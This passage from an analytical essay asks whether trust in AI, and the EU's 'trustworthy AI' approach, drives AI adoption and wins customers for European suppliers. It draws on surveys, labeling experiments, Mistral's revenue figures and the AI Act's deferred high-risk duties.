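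A country where more people trust AI can still have lower AI use, even if people who trust AI are much more likely to use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 25% of people in country A trust AI, and 70% of them use it, compared with 40% of everyone else. In country B, 45% trust AI, and 35% of them use it, compared with 10% of everyone else. About 48% of people in country A then use AI, but only about 21% in country B, because something other than trust makes people in A more likely to use it, whether or not they trust it.

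Income could explain some of the differences in AI use between countries. Richer countries tend to have more office jobs and more companies that can pay for software and training, so use can be high there even if trust is low. Euronews (2026) quotes Aleksandra Przegalińska, a professor at Kozminski University in Warsaw, who attributes Norway's high use of AI at work to its digital public sector, public trust, skills and employers' practices. All four may contribute, but a ranking of countries cannot separate their effects.

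Company size explains almost none of the gap in AI use between Bulgaria and the EU, although a larger share of small companies could lower a country's overall figure. In Bulgaria, 7.2% of small companies, 13.3% of medium-sized ones and 26.2% of large ones use AI, less than half the EU level in every group. If Bulgaria had the EU's mix of roughly 83% small, 14% medium-sized and 3% large companies, its overall figure would be 8.6%, compared with the actual 8.55%. Size is a good guide to which companies within a country use AI, but Bulgaria must be behind the EU for other reasons.

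Measurement may also differ between countries. Euronews' *Who uses AI in Europe and where it's still taboo* (2026) reports that only 2.1% of Hungarians used generative AI for private purposes in 2025, compared with 12.8% in Italy, the next-lowest country. A gap that large suggests a problem with the data, so the table leaves Hungary out.

### Trust and use over time

Comparing each country with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its wealth and mix of companies change little in two years. Gillespie and her colleagues surveyed five EU countries in both 2022 and 2024.

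| Country | Willingness to rely on AI (1–7), 2022 | 2024 | Employees using AI at work, 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4.1 | 4.0 | 53% | 69% |
| Finland | 3.4 | 3.4 | 56% | 57% |
| France | 3.9 | 3.5 | 40% | 57% |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.6 | 41% | 50% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 3.6 | 31% | 49% |

On average, willingness to rely on AI fell from 3.9 to 3.6 while use at work rose from 44% to 56%, so growing trust cannot have driven the increase. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, trust fell by at least 0.4 points and use rose by 9 to 18 percentage points. Official figures show that the share of companies using AI also rose steeply, from 3% in 2021 to 23.4% in 2025 in Estonia and from 16% to 37.8% in Finland.

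But the fall in trust and the rise in use may concern different kinds of AI. Gillespie and colleagues compared the two years using only the questions about AI in general, in healthcare and in human resources, because the 2022 survey did not ask about generative AI. Much of the growth in use probably came from chatbots, and people could have become warier of hiring software while they grew comfortable with ChatGPT. A separate question about trust in AI at work is more comparable with use at work, and the average answer to it across the five countries fell only from 4.1 to 4.0. The researchers also slightly changed the question about employees' use between the surveys.

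The tools became far more capable and were often free, which could have raised use despite distrust, so use might still have grown faster with more trust. If distrust slowed the growth, use should have grown most where trust held up best, other things being equal. Estonia fits this pattern, since its trust was almost unchanged and its use rose by 16 points. Finland does not, because its trust was also unchanged but its use at work rose by only one point. The Netherlands and France also don't fit, since they lost trust and their use rose by 18 and 17 points. Five countries are too few to rule out an effect of trust, but they show that use can grow quickly without an increase in trust.

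## Whether trustworthiness wins customers

Trustworthiness would give European suppliers an advantage only if buyers recognised it, preferred it, and accepted a higher price or weaker performance to get it.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent (odds ratio 1.52), but trust did not significantly predict how much they would pay. Growing trust in AI as a whole may therefore bring customers to every supplier without letting any of them charge more.

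For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among each leading assistant's users, 35% to 37% trusted AI in general, so general trust hardly explains which assistant they chose. Of the users who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT by trust, 59% put Claude higher. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

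Trust in a particular assistant also seems to depend on having used it. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Part of that gap must be selection, since people rarely start using a product they distrust. But a little-known European supplier would probably still need customers before most people had any reason to trust it.

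### What Europeans say they would buy

In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 58% of Europeans were willing to pay slightly more to switch to an EU-based digital provider, The Brussels Times reports. The share ranged from 76% in Denmark to 35% in Estonia, according to *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026). Estonians trust AI slightly more than Danes do in the Melbourne survey, so willingness to switch must depend on something other than trust in AI. The question also covered all digital services and gave no price, so a respondent could have been thinking of paying an extra euro a month for email.

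The factors most likely to encourage a switch were greater security and reliability (50%) and better protection of personal data (49%). Both are close to the EU's definition of trustworthy AI, which makes this the poll's best evidence for the Commission's view. However, people who would switch for better security may not believe that European providers offer it.

"Reliability" may also mean that no foreign government can turn the service off. In June 2026, a few months after the poll, the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A European supplier protects its customers from that risk by being based in Europe, regardless of how well its models behave.

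IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), a survey of 3,010 adults in nine EU countries and the UK, found that 63% preferred European security technology even at a higher price. The question's examples were cybersecurity, surveillance systems and defence equipment, which governments buy more often than households do. The survey also found that 72% wanted sensitive public data to stay with European providers. Neither question was about AI or the respondents' own money. Only 40% would accept higher prices for smartphones, computers and electric cars to reduce reliance on China.

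Companies may prefer European products for reasons other than trustworthiness, as a German survey suggests. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked 604 companies with 20 or more workers where they would like their AI to come from. In its *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), 93% favoured a German supplier, 51% an American one and only 38% a French one. If these companies wanted the protection of EU law, French AI should have done about as well as German AI, because the AI Act binds both. They may have wanted support in German or a supplier they knew.

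The Commission now describes the public's preference in terms of independence too. Its *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026) presents the Eurobarometer as support for "a more autonomous European digital future" and does not mention ethical AI as a selling point.

### What they use and pay for

The most detailed recent figures on which AI services people use come from Germany. The table combines Bitkom's surveys of 603 companies (*KI aus China?*, 2026) and 1,003 people aged 16 and over (*Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche*, 2026). Respondents could name several services. A dash means no figure is available.

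| Service | Companies that use AI, July–August 2026 | People who use AI, February–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, US) | 76% | 71% |
| Copilot (Microsoft, US) | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini (Google, US) | 28% | 50% |
| Llama or Meta AI (Meta, US) | 8% | 35% |
| SAP's AI functions (Germany) | 6% | – |
| Claude (Anthropic, US) | 3% | 5% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2% | 8% |
| Mistral (France) | 0% | 4% |

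Each of the three leading American AI providers gained six or seven percentage points among companies in a year, although the 2026 interviews began only weeks after the US government had cut off access to Anthropic's models. Among the public, twice as many AI users chose the Chinese DeepSeek as chose Mistral's Le Chat. Yet 67% of Germans said they would like to use a German AI.

Mistral's zero may partly reflect the small sample. If about a third of the 603 companies used AI, as in the previous year's survey, roughly 200 answered this question, and a supplier with a true share of 1% could easily go unmentioned. Companies may also use Mistral's models inside other software without knowing it. The result might be quite different in France, Mistral's home market.

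Inconvenience explains some of the gap between what Germans want and what they use. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Desire for more software from Europe* summarises another Bitkom survey, of 1,004 Germans. In it, 62% said they would accept short-term disadvantages for digital independence, but 55% found switching to European providers too cumbersome, and only 6% used European AI tools.

People who don't use AI are also potential customers, and Bitkom's figures on them support the trust argument more than Eurostat's do. Bitkom, unlike Eurostat, recorded lack of trust as a reason for not using AI. The most common reason, given by 54% of non-users, was that they were used to other tools such as web search, while 44% cited a lack of trust and 36% said they had no need for AI. A supplier that earned non-users' trust might therefore gain customers, but nothing in the survey suggests that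 they would choose a European one.

People who already pay for AI mostly pay for performance. In Bitkom's *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026), 13% of German AI users had a paid subscription and spent an average of €20 a month. Of these subscribers, 67% paid for more capable models and 38% for better data protection. The last two percentages come from only about 75 people, and many of those who paid for data protection may have done so by upgrading from the free version of an American product.

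Mistral's revenue is more encouraging for Europe than its share of users. Its annualised revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and about 60% of it came from Europe, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* that in April the company forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year. OpenAI had revenue of $3.6 billion and Anthropic about $1 billion in 2024, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research. Mistral's annualised revenue in early 2026 was therefore about a ninth of OpenAI's 2024 revenue.

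Mistral has just over 125 enterprise clients, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, so it can grow quickly without showing up in a survey of ordinary companies. These clients are the best evidence that being European can win business. The Decoder attributes the growth largely to fear that American foreign policy could cut Europe off from American technology. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* offers customers "control, choice and independence" and promises that their data will stay inside their own organisation. The pitch includes privacy and the ability to audit a system, which are parts of trustworthy AI, but not fairness or social well-being.

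### Experiments with labels and certificates

A label could help buyers to recognise a trustworthy product, if it changes what they do. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested this with 520 people in Germany, who imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Each person saw one of four advisers:

- an AI system with no quality assurance
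- an AI system with a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety tests
- an AI system with a mathematical proof that it respects clients' risk preferences
- a certified human

Participants gave the uncertified adviser an average of €51,673, the certified one €54,454 and the mathematically verified one €56,020, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants who trusted the adviser more did give it more money, as the Commission would expect, and trust accounted for about 24% of the variation in the amounts. But the certificate did not raise trust, which averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale without any assurance and 3.06 with the certificate.

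The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the certificate's effect was about €2,800, with a margin of error of about ±€7,600. The money was imaginary, and the researchers told participants that the certificate did not guarantee that the system worked correctly. Many certificates have the same limitation, but pointing it out may have made this one less persuasive.

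The word "trustworthy" seems to have little effect by itself. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them to judge three situations involving AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to those judgements, although people who read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent.

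Other studies have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses one possible explanation, that labels work best for systems people already find moderately trustworthy. A label might then do more for an unfamiliar European assistant than for ChatGPT, because most people have already made up their minds about ChatGPT. That would help European suppliers, but it remains a conjecture until someone tests it with competing products.

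Studies of what people would pay are more favourable. Zou had each American participant choose six times between two invented subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou calculated the price rise that would cancel out each feature's appeal. Participants put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on preventing staff from reading their conversations. That is a large premium compared with the €20 that German subscribers spend. But Zou left the "neither" answers out of the calculation, so the figure does not cover people who would refuse to pay for any plan, and most German AI users pay nothing.

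*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) gave participants a financial incentive to bid honestly for a "privacy label" that reveals data-security problems in future AI systems. On average, they offered more than the theoretical optimum. This suggests that people will pay for reliable information about privacy, but the label in the experiment was never wrong, and a real certificate might be.

### The AI Act as reassurance or deterrent

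Supporters of the AI Act hope it will build trust across the whole market, as a label does for one product. eco (2026), the German internet industry's association, writes that Europe needs rules that create trust without slowing innovation. It says the Act "can make an important contribution" to this, provided authorities apply it practically and in moderation.

A critic of the Act can still believe that trust wins customers. Ralf Wintergerst, Bitkom's president, said in 2026 that European companies could gain an advantage through data protection and trust. A year earlier, Bitkom had quoted him warning that the duties for high-risk systems threatened "an emergency stop for innovation" in that field unless they were delayed by at least two years. He blamed missing technical standards and the resulting legal uncertainty.

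In that 2025 survey, 56% of companies thought the Act brought German businesses more disadvantages than advantages. Only 24% expected it to affect them, so at least 32% held that view without expecting to be affected. Of those that expected to be affected, 93% foresaw a lot of work.

Yet 36% of the companies used AI, and the Act already required those that did to make sure their staff understood it. At least 12% of companies were therefore using AI without recognising that the Act affected them, so the Act can hardly have reassured or deterred them.

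None of this isolates the effect of the Act. Companies' opinions of a law are not evidence of what they would have bought without it, and because the Act applies throughout the EU, there is no comparable group of European companies outside it. Complaints about legal uncertainty may also be about data protection or copyright law. Among EU companies that had considered AI but did not use it, the share citing unclear legal consequences rose only from 52.5% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025, according to AI Council at BCCI. The Act's first duties began to apply between those two surveys, so they do not seem to have raised or lowered legal doubt much.

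The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also cannot explain the rise in enterprise AI use up to 2025, because companies did not have to meet them until 2 August 2026. Some suppliers may have prepared early, but their customers had no legal assurance of this.

On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved the amendment that defers these duties, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It could take effect only after publication in the EU's Official Journal, which had not happened by 22 July. If it was published before 2 August, the high-risk duties have never applied; otherwise they applied only briefly. Either way, surveys from the first half of 2026 cannot show their effect.

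The amendment also narrows the Act. Products whose AI only assists users or improves performance will no longer automatically count as high-risk, according to The Brussels Times. The Act will therefore give buyers less assurance about these products. The Commission calls the new rules "simpler" and "innovation-friendly", while Ava Lee, a campaigner at People vs Big Tech, defends the existing ones as "the rulebooks that protect citizens".

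American suppliers must meet the high-risk duties too, so a buyer can't use compliance to choose between two legal products. A voluntary certificate could help if it were strict enough for some suppliers to fail.

### Public contracts, health and finance

Assurance probably matters more to a hospital or a bank than to someone choosing a chatbot. Hospitals and banks employ people who can read technical documents, and they answer to regulators when a system fails. One selling point they can check is whether a product runs on their own premises. Deutscher notes that customers can run Mistral's AI agent, Vibe, this way, which makes it easier to comply with the rules in some industries.

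Consumers are harder to reassure about AI in finance. In IE University's survey, 81% would not let AI manage their personal finances, so a certificate would have to overcome a lot of distrust. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional credentials very important, but the TÜV certificate made no clear difference in their own experiment. A bank might still require a certificate to satisfy its supervisor, even if its clients ignore it.

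The AI Act adds to the safety rules that medical devices already have to meet, so Bitkom wants the Act's requirements to be more flexible in healthcare. A hospital may get much of its assurance from the older rules, which would make the Act's contribution hard to detect.

Governments have so far favoured European suppliers mainly for security reasons. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in January 2026 to use Mistral's AI on national infrastructure, which Time (2026) describes as one of Europe's first big purchases of "sovereign" AI. In June the Commission proposed rules that would effectively bar non-European companies from the most sensitive public contracts, including some in defence and healthcare, according to Trindade Pereira. Such rules could bring European suppliers a lot of business because of where they are based, whether or not they are more trustworthy.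 A public tender that gave extra points for independent safety tests, whatever the bidder's nationality, would better show whether trustworthiness wins customers.
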